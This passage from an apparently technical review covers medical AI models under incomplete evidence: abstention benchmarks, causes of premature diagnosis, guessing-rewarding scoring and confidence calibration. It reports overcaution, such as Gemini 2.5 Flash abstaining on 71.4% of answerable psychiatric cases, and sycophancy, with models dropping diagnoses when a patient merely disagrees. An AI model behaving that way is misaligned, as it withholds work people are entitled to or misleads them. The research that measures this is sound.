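Offering both "none of these" and "insufficient information" as options would separate the two. Researchers could remove the correct answer from some questions and a decisive finding from others, then check whether models choose the option that fits. Until someone does this, the 38.2% is best read as how often GPT-4o declines to choose from a list of wrong answers.

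### Brain scans without the tumour

Researchers can remove the evidence more cleanly from a scan, because they can see which images show the disease. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used MRI scans from 90 patients with brain tumours. Half had glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. The two can look very alike on a scan, but laboratory examination of tissue had established each patient's diagnosis.

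An MRI scan is a stack of images, or slices. Two neuroradiologists outlined the tumour and the surrounding swelling, and Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed any tumour or swelling. The models then had to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure". The patients had two kinds of scan: one used an injected contrast agent that highlights the active parts of a tumour, and the other, called T2, shows water in the tissue and is good at revealing swelling.

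| Model | "Unsure" on contrast scans, complete → tumour removed | "Unsure" on T2 scans, complete → tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% → 73.3% | 8.9% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% → 68.9% | 28.9% → 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% → 41.1% | 10.0% → 77.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% → 23.9% | 34.4% → 72.2% |

All four models abstained far more often when the scans no longer showed the tumour. But MedGemma, Google's medical model, still gave a definite diagnosis for 76.1% of the contrast scans, despite its training on medical data. Its answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Khoramfar and colleagues kept all the slices but listed the two diagnoses in the opposite order, MedGemma changed its answer for 59.1% of the contrast scans and 67.8% of the T2 scans.

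To check that "unsure" was the right answer, a neuroradiologist read 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnoses or how many slices were missing. The neuroradiologist answered "unsure" and judged the remaining images insufficient for all 30. This was a small check, but it tested the label directly, and the result was much clearer than the one for MedAbstain's deletions.

The complete scans had no such audit. They show the tumour but may not contain enough evidence to tell glioblastoma from metastasis. On complete T2 scans, GPT-5.4 gave a definite answer for 82 patients and was right about 47 of them, or 57%, compared with about half for a coin toss. Conventional image-analysis programs, trained on tumours that experts had outlined, reached 78–79% on the same kind of scan, so the images contain useful information. Still, "unsure" might have been the better answer for many complete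 scans, and the test can't show which ones. It therefore hardly measures unnecessary abstention, although it measures premature judgment well.

Removing the whole tumour is also an extreme deletion. In practice, a radiologist is more likely to face a blurred scan, or one without contrast, that shows the tumour but not the feature that would settle the diagnosis. A model that abstains when the tumour has been removed may still answer too confidently on a scan like that.

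### What happens when the prompt asks for caution

Telling models to be careful might keep them from judging too early. Watanabe and colleagues tried this with a prompt in which the user claims to face prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes. The prompt tells the model to think step by step and to choose "unable to determine" whenever it is unsure.

| Model | Determinable cases, basic → cautious | Undetermined cases, basic → cautious |
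|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.11 → 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.34 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.32 → 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Llama 4 Maverick's caution had a serious drawback. It got five more undetermined cases right but four more determinable cases wrong. Its 0.86 is the highest score on undetermined cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better overall, scoring 0.77 on undetermined cases and 0.93 on determinable ones.

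In Watanabe and colleagues' test, the cautious prompt raised the score on undetermined cases for all eight models and lowered the score on determinable cases for only two. They still conclude that reducing premature judgments "inevitably increases unnecessary abstention", based on a negative correlation (−0.45) between the two scores across all combinations of model and prompt. That correlation partly reflects differences between models, since some abstain more than others whatever the prompt.

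The comparison still overstates the warning's effect, because the cautious prompt also told the models to think step by step, which the basic prompt did not. A third prompt asked for step-by-step thinking without mentioning mistakes or prison, so we can separate the two effects by converting the published scores back into numbers of cases and adding these up across the eight models.

| Prompt | Determinable cases right, out of 214 | Undetermined cases right, out of 226 |
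|---|---|---|
| Basic | 190 | 100 |
| Step by step | 193 | 124 |
| Step by step, with the warning | 185 | 144 |

Thinking step by step led to 24 more right answers on undetermined cases without reducing the number on determinable ones. It also accounted for all of GPT-5.2's improvement from 0.11 to 0.57. Adding the warning then led to 20 more right answers on undetermined cases but 8 fewer on determinable ones. The trade-off therefore comes from the warning, and it is milder than "inevitably" suggests.

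Whether the warning helps overall depends on the mix of cases. It raised the share of right answers by about 9 percentage points on undetermined cases and lowered it by about 4 on determinable ones. If errors on the two kinds of case are equally harmful, the warning does more good than harm unless determinable cases outnumber undetermined ones by more than about 2.4 to 1. That ratio is rough, since a handful of answers could shift it, but a clinic where the missing items rarely matter could easily exceed it.

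Khoramfar and colleagues got a cleaner result with GPT-5.4. Their standard prompt already told models to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, and they repeated the test with more explicit guidance to do so. After tumour removal, "unsure" answers rose from 73.3% to 80.0% on contrast scans and from 90.0% to 97.8% on T2 scans. On complete scans, they stayed at 3.3% for contrast and rose from 8.9% to 10.0% for T2. In total, the guidance produced 13 more abstentions on scans with the tumour removed and one more on complete scans. GPT-5.4 evidently applied the guidance to the right scans, although it still gave a definite diagnosis for a fifth of the contrast scans with the tumour removed.

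These cases were probably easier to tell apart than those in ClinDet-Bench. A scan with no visible tumour looks very different from one with a tumour, whereas a determinable case may differ from an undetermined one by a single phrase. A prompt can make a model more willing to abstain, but the model still has to work out when it should.

General warnings about uncertainty had almost no effect on the models' confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to the original 500 questions, ranging from a remark that some details might be incomplete to a warning that there might not be enough information to be certain of a diagnosis. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, and GPT-5's from 0.81 to 0.80. The researchers interpret this as a failure to take signs of uncertainty into account. However, the warnings were untrue, because the questions were unchanged and the right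 answer was still on the list. GPT-5's accuracy also stayed at 82–84%, so it had no good reason to become less confident. GPT-4o was overconfident to begin with, but a false warning is a poor test of whether it can recognise when information is actually missing.

### Cases in which the evidence arrives in stages

Every case also starts with an incomplete record, even when no one has deleted anything. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model worked through every case three times, receiving it in stages and answering questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment.

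Differential diagnosis was the weakest area for nearly all the models. Their failure rate, the share of questions they didn't answer fully correctly, often exceeded 80% in this area and was lowest for final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, published a comment that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

The 80% failure rate is due in large part to strict marking. Each question has several correct options, and a model got full credit only if it included all of them and no wrong ones. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), a failure rate of 80%. The results were also analyzed with a statistical model of accuracy, which is less strict. Compared with questions about tests, accuracy there was only 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis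 questions and 13 points higher on final diagnosis questions. Differential diagnosis is harder for these models, but not by as much as the failure rates suggest.

Rao and colleagues also combine accuracy in five areas into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plot the five accuracies as a five-sided shape and divide its area by the largest possible area. The score ranges from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ranges from 0.81 to 0.90. A model with the same accuracy, a, in all five areas would score a², so most of the wider spread comes from squaring. The two measures rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.98).

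Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their scoring can't establish this, because it marks a model as failing whether it lists too many diseases or too few. None of the questions let the models abstain, and the researchers did not turn on the optional reasoning settings, which might have helped the models. The cases are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. The study does show that getting the final diagnosis right is weak evidence that a model reasoned well earlier in the case.

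Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, comes closer to measuring how someone responds to each new piece of evidence. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and decides whether it makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. For the patient with chest pain, a normal coronary angiogram would make an ordinary heart attack less likely, and an old knee operation should change nothing. The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts who answer the same questions.

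McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 750 such questions and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident doctors and 300 senior physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%; Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The better models matched students on several exams but did worse than senior residents and senior physicians. Models trained to reason chose strong, definitive answers too often.

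They were especially poor at recognising irrelevant facts. McCoy told The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant detail, and that models treated such details as significant around 90% of the time (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). This mistake differs from overlooking missing evidence but could have the same result, because a model that gives weight to every detail will tend to overestimate the support for a diagnosis.

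PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give this mixed support. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, but o3, also a reasoning model, later came first. Step-by-step thinking also helped on ClinDet-Bench, where a model can check a rule item by item. It may help less in judging how much a single fact should count, because there is no rule to check. The reference answers for such judgments are also less certain, since they record the opinions of a panel of experts rather than what was wrong with a patient.

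All of these tests either limit the model to a fixed set of answers or mark its answers against one. In practice, a model can also ask a question. OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) scores free-text replies in realistic health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, lists its seven themes, two of which concern missing evidence. One of these, "context-seeking", covers noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most useful part of it. A model that did this for the patient with chest pain would ask about an angiogram instead of just saying that it couldn't decide.

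The other theme, "responding under uncertainty", covers whether a model hedges appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain. Further tests on the patient can resolve only the first kind of uncertainty, and a single score for the theme can't show which kind a model handles well.

Rao and colleagues doubt that HealthBench is realistic, because its developers used language models to write test cases and marking criteria. *Medmarks* describes most of the conversations as synthetic. Physicians were more involved in one subset of 3,671 examples, for which several of them validated the 34 marking criteria.

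## Why models give a confident diagnosis when criteria are unmet

A model that treats a heart attack diagnosis as established without an angiogram may have checked the wrong criteria or assumed what the angiogram would show. It may also have detected that the test was missing and answered anyway, because its training rewarded answers or because the user asked for one. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Researchers have tested a few of these causes experimentally. The evidence for the others comes from comparing models or reading their reasoning, and some of the explanations are conjecture.

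### Checking the wrong criteria

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why off-the-shelf models so rarely flagged incomplete notes: the models misdiagnosed patients and so used the wrong criteria, and they tended to assume that a note contained all the evidence a diagnosis needs. Both reasons are interpretations of the results, and the study didn't test either one separately.

The published scores allow a rough test of the first reason. DeepSeek-R1-70B flagged 5.7% of the incomplete Boston notes and named the right disease in about 20% of all notes. If misdiagnosis had been the only obstacle, the model would have flagged every incomplete note it diagnosed correctly. That would be about 20% of the incomplete notes, assuming it diagnosed them as accurately as complete ones. Even if all its correct flags fell on notes it diagnosed correctly, it missed more than 70% of the gaps in those notes.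 If it named the right disease in only 10% of the incomplete notes, it still missed at least 43%.

Zhou and colleagues' tests of commercial models also show that a wrong diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. The models were given the true diagnosis and the criteria, yet even the best of them misjudged the evidence in about a third of the PubMed Central reports. A wrong diagnosis may still be part of the explanation, but measuring how much it contributes would require giving the models the same reports without the diagnosis.

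A model can also flag an incomplete note without naming the right disease. On the six held-out diseases, the trained models flagged an average of 47% of the incomplete notes but named the right disease in only 26–29% of all notes.

### Assuming the missing value

The second reason, that models treat a note as complete, fits what Watanabe and colleagues found when a physician read the models' reasoning in ClinDet-Bench. The physician classified all 125 wrong answers that the eight models gave when told to think step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and drew a definite conclusion from it. In another 18 (14.4%), the model treated the missing item as a reason not to calculate the score at all, or chose the more severe answer as a precaution. Five errors fitted neither description. (The paper gives the total number of answers as 333, but its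 case counts add up to 666, so the models were wrong about 19% of the time, not 38%.)

Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the 46-year-old man with pancreatitis shows how such an error unfolds. The model began by listing the eight items of the Glasgow-Imrie score with their cut-offs. It then checked the four recorded items:

- age 46, where more than 55 scores a point;
- white cell count 14,200, where more than 15,000 does;
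- glucose 120 mg/dL, where more than 180 does;
- blood oxygen 78 mmHg, where less than 60 does.

That gave him no points. Next, the model listed the four missing results and noted that abnormal ones could still make the disease severe. These steps were correct and should have led to "unable to determine". But the model then discounted the missing results because the other four were normal, and concluded that the criteria "are not met based on the provided description".

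The model had clearly detected the gap. Its last sentence could mean that the description doesn't show severe disease, which is true, or that the man doesn't have it, which is unjustified. Some of the other 101 errors may involve the same confusion, although the question offered "unable to determine" as a separate answer.

This evidence is descriptive because the physician sorted the errors after the fact, and the main category nearly restates the error. The only wrong answers on an undetermined case are "met" and "not met". Each is right only for some values of the missing items, so almost any wrong answer can be read as an assumption about those values. With this prompt, the models made 102 errors on undetermined cases, and the category also contains 102 errors. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

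Watanabe and colleagues suggest that models judge prematurely because they learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and so may tend to produce plausible completions. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by keeping the scoring rule the same and varying how often the missing result is abnormal in patients like the one described. If the explanation is right, models should judge prematurely more often when the missing result is usually normal than when normal and abnormal results are both quite likely.

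### Training text that ends with an answer

A published case report usually ends with a diagnosis, and an exam question comes with an answer key. A model trained on many such texts has probably seen few in which a doctor reviews the findings and concludes that they don't establish any disease. Exam-style medical tests have the same bias. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they typically assume the right answer and the information needed to reach it are both present.

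The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on many more unresolved cases than the other. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest available evidence with *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, most of them outside medicine. They tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The developers started with a base model that only predicts text, then trained it to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people prefer, and finally to get checkable tasks right.

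In most situations, the first two training stages made the model abstain more often when it should. But on questions that left out necessary context, the situation closest to an incomplete patient record, abstention dropped sharply once the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this happened because the examples included few such questions. The drop is a measured effect of that training stage, but the explanation is conjecture until someone adds such questions to the examples and checks whether the drop disappears. ConfiDx shows that training on incomplete notes can make models flag them, but this doesn't confirm the explanation, because such training could work even if the drop had a different cause.

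Better training text might not be enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that has only learned to predict text will produce some plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if its training text contains no false statements and plenty of "I don't know". These errors concern facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

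Like a birthday, a patient's calcium level can't be inferred from general knowledge. But a model can check whether the calcium result is in the patient's note, while for a birthday it has to judge whether it remembers the date. The proof therefore applies better to gaps in a model's knowledge than to gaps in a record.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model not to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

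Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

This is greater than zero only if p(1 + k) > k, so a model should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

The table applies the rule to Patient A, who has a single HbA1c of 7.0%. The example uses an invented figure of 85% for the share of patients like her who turn out to have diabetes.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer if p is above | Average score for answering "diabetes" | Better choice |
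|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.50 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Even with a penalty of 3, the best-scoring answer is "diabetes", although her record doesn't meet the criteria. A penalty discourages unlikely guesses, but it doesn't teach a model to distinguish a probable diagnosis from an established one. A test has to score the model's judgment about the evidence separately to do that, as ConfiDx's test does.

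The arithmetic is certain, and the scoring it describes is common. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". It is harder to establish that this scoring made current models overconfident. OpenAI, where two of the researchers work, wrote in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title.

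A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The experiment also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but also the number of right ones, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard. When the instructions stated how much abstaining was worth and the scoring matched, models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty for wrong answers. The experiment shows how a scoring rule can favour the version of a model that gives more wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how often developers have chosen that version.

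The same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. The models abstained more often as the stated stakes rose. But Kalai and colleagues report that, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better if they had never answered. A model that knew its chances of being right and followed the rule would have avoided this, so these models must also have overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule.

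In ClinDet-Bench, "unable to determine" is the right answer to a third of the cases and earns full credit, so guessing has no built-in advantage. Scoring can therefore affect a model's answers only through habits the model has already learned.

### Training for reasoning, and time to reason

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at recognizing missing information. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, pairing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

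Because each pair shares the same starting model, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. But there are only two pairs, and another model classified whether each reply was an abstention, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time. On MediQ, the medical diagnosis dataset in the collection, models almost never abstained when they should have, so the average mostly reflects other subjects.

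The Tülu 3 models provide further evidence, since their last stage of training, which rewarded checkable answers, made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise that the clear-cut reward pushes models towards definite answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models with a prompt that warned of possible missing information, and they again abstained less well than their ordinary versions.

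Results conflict on whether giving a model more time to reason makes it better at withholding an answer when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues limited s1.1's reasoning to between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words). With more tokens, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric test, varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason. Premature diagnoses fell when the model could reason briefly, then rose again when it could reason at length.

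Asking models to reason step by step has generally helped. Guo and colleagues tried this with 17 models on three sets of medical questions from which they had removed the right answer.

| Source | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Reasoning training, two pairs of models | Abstention fell by 24% on average |
| Machcha and colleagues | Thinking mode switched on, Qwen models | Abstention fell slightly |
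| *Ask Before You Diagnose* | Reasoning allowance of 0, 128 or 2,048 tokens | Premature diagnoses: 24.2%, 18.9%, 23.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt, 17 models | Abstention rose by 8.5%, 4.0% and 2.4% on the three sets |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt, eight models | More right answers on undetermined cases for every model |

Every row except the first compares a model with itself, so these comparisons measure the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of reasoning training. The two findings are compatible because training that rewards a final answer may make a model less likely to stop without one, while asking it to work through a rule item by item may reveal that an item is missing.

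The size of the benefit depends heavily on the model. In ClinDet-Bench, GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of the 24 additional right answers on undetermined cases. Not all reasoning models did worse on these cases. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, while o3-pro did worse.

Models can also be too cautious. In the psychiatric test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the largest reasoning allowance abstained in 71.4% of the cases that contained enough information. More reasoning fixed neither this error nor the opposite one, diagnosing without enough information, so a general lack of caution can't explain this model's behaviour.

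### Seeing the gap and answering anyway

Several studies suggest that reasoning models often detect missing information but fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues examined both the reasoning and the final answers, and found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning, followed by definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the models identified the missing information early but kept writing.

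*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes training models to abstain once they detect that information is missing. After this training, models that detected missing information abstained nearly 100% of the time. This is experimental evidence that detecting missing information and acting on it are separable, and that training can change whether models act on it.

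One possible reason for the failure is that models are trained to follow instructions. A user who asks "Which disease does this patient have?" implies that there is an answer, and the model may supply one even when it could have recognized that the evidence was insufficient. If so, the definite answer reveals little about whether the model can judge evidence.

Experiments that changed the instructions support this reading. In Machcha and colleagues' test, adding an option to abstain changed the models' behaviour far more than deleting a key clue did. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a standing instruction that described when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with no significant loss of precision.

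The wording of the option also affects how often a model rejects wrong answers. In the hardest set of cases used by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong answers more than 50% of the time when it could choose "None of the above". The rate fell to 25% when the option was "I don't know" and to 20% when it was "I need assistance". GPT-5.2 must therefore have been able to reject the listed answers in many cases where it chose one of them. But part of the difference could arise because "I don't know" is inaccurate for a model that has worked out the right diagnosis and can't find it in the list.

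Following instructions can't explain all the errors. Every prompt in ClinDet-Bench offers "unable to determine" as an answer, yet with the basic prompt the models gave definite answers to more than half of the undetermined cases. Zhou and colleagues asked the commercial models directly whether the evidence was sufficient, so answering "no" would have followed the instruction. Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the options could make models choose wrong answers more often, which is hard to explain if models give wrong answers only because they have no option to abstain.

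Gemini 3 Pro's pancreatitis answer is also evidence that obedience doesn't fully explain why models diagnose confidently when criteria are unmet. The model had permission to abstain and had listed the missing results, but it still treated an unlikely outcome as impossible. Permission would help a model that had reached the right conclusion but not stated it, whereas this model needed to reason differently about what the missing results could change.

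### How this differs from premature closure in people

Premature closure seems to work differently in people. In a study by Al Essa and colleagues, medical students hurried through cases that began with a misleading detail. When the detail came at the end, their accuracy still fell, from 0.27 to 0.17, but their reading speed did not change significantly. So even in people, hurrying explains only some of the errors. The students who read faster may have been trying to confirm their first idea.

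In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reasoning models wrote at length on questions where they should have abstained. Telling them to slow down, as one might tell a student who rushes, may therefore not help.

Al Essa and colleagues argue that doctors are vulnerable to misleading details mainly when they don't know which findings distinguish similar diseases. In ClinDet-Bench, by contrast, the models had knowledge of the scoring rules and often identified the missing items, but did not check whether those items could change the result.

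## Reading uncertainty from a model's own confidence

A model may give a definite diagnosis but name a different disease when asked the same question again. Researchers have found many ways to turn such signs of uncertainty into a confidence score, which a clinic could use to send low-scoring answers to a doctor. Most of these scores estimate how likely the answer is to be right, not whether the record meets the diagnostic criteria, so an answer can score high even when the record does not meet them.

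### Three ways to get a score

The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number, either along with the diagnosis or in a second request that includes the model's first answer. This works with any model. But the number is generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to average or multiply the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the diagnosis. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to make the probabilities available. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their test because the company does not release those models' token probabilities.

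Token probabilities also depend on wording. Suppose a model would write "myocardial infarction" with probability 0.45, "heart attack" with probability 0.40 and "Takotsubo syndrome" with probability 0.15. The first two terms name the same disease, so that disease has a total probability of 0.85, although the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.45.

Sampling avoids this problem. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a researcher can ask the same question 10 or 15 times, group the answers by meaning and measure how well they agree. One measure of disagreement is semantic entropy,

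H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all mean "heart attack" give an entropy of 0. Eight for heart attack and two for Takotsubo give 0.50, and five of each give 0.69. The drawback is cost, since ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one.

### Measuring whether the score is any good

Three measures appear in most studies:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by size.
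- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

Low values are better for the first two. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A confidence score can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, two invented models each get 80 of 100 diagnoses right.

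| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.91 for wrong ones | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use its confidence to find the 20 wrong answers. The second model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but a doctor who took 91% at face value would trust every mistake. Rescaling the numbers could fix the second model's confidence but not the first's.

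### What the comparisons found

Early results on hospital patients were poor. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and blood results of 660 patients and asked them to estimate the probabilities of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. AUROC averaged 0.51 when the models stated a probability and 0.50 when the researchers used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". A conventional statistical program trained on the same data did better on all three diseases.

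The token probabilities for "yes" always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's results. Even so, their calibration error for sepsis was 0.07, slightly lower than the conventional program's 0.09. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients, so a nearly constant answer of about 0.33 was fairly close on average. For heart failure, present in 11%, the error was 0.21 with one model and 0.25 with the other. Gao and colleagues state in their subtitle that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, which is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes back.

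*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Savage and colleagues that compared ways to measure a model's uncertainty on diagnosis and treatment questions. Agreement between sampled answers performed best, though its calibration still left room for improvement. The models' own stated confidence performed poorly.

Testoni and Calixto extended the comparison to ten open models and 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy was again the strongest method overall. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-70B in six common specialties:

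| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.088 |

The hesitation method needs only one answer per question. It measures the length of the written reasoning, counts the questions the model poses to itself and the times it writes "Wait", and combines these in a formula. Its calibration error is low partly because Testoni and Calixto fitted the formula to 40% of the questions using the known answers, an advantage the other methods lacked. The formula also has to be refitted for each model. "Wait" lowered the estimated confidence in an answer from DeepSeek-R1-70B but raised it for another reasoning model, s1.1-32B.

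A score can work better in one specialty than in another even when the model is equally accurate in both. GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of the questions correctly in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but the AUROC of its semantic entropy was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. All these questions had four options, which makes it easy to see whether two answers agree, but free-text diagnoses are harder to group.

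Some newer models state their confidence much better than those in the early studies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 non-medical questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than this baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

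ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, because the two models in question are the two that tied at 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that lost to the guesser are better evidence that a capable model can be a bad judge of its own answers. On medical exam questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident.

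Rating confidence on a coarse scale can hide most of the information about a model's certainty. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested whether models abandon a diagnosis when a patient disagrees with it. The models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, whatever their internal certainty. Every model gave up diagnoses rated 5 less often than those with lower ratings, so the ratings did carry some information. But when a patient disagreed without naming another disease, MedGemma-27B dropped 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5%. The disagreement added no new test result, so a top rating was a poor sign that the diagnosis rested on firm evidence.

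### A set of diagnoses instead of a number

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, say 90%. It requires a group of cases with known answers, called the calibration set. In the simpler of the two versions that Machcha and colleagues used, each possible answer gets the score

s = 1 − f

where f is the probability the model gives it, so unlikely answers have high scores.

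Suppose a researcher computes the score of the right answer in each of 99 calibration cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The 90th score becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the set consists of every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off. If she is drawn from the same population, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so the set has a 90% chance of containing that diagnosis.

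For the patient with chest pain, suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and the model gives these probabilities:

| Diagnosis | Probability, f | Score, 1 − f | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Takotsubo syndrome | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Pericarditis | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Myocarditis | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The result is a set of two diagnoses, and an angiogram would help tell them apart. For this patient, the set is more useful than the single answer "heart attack, 55%".

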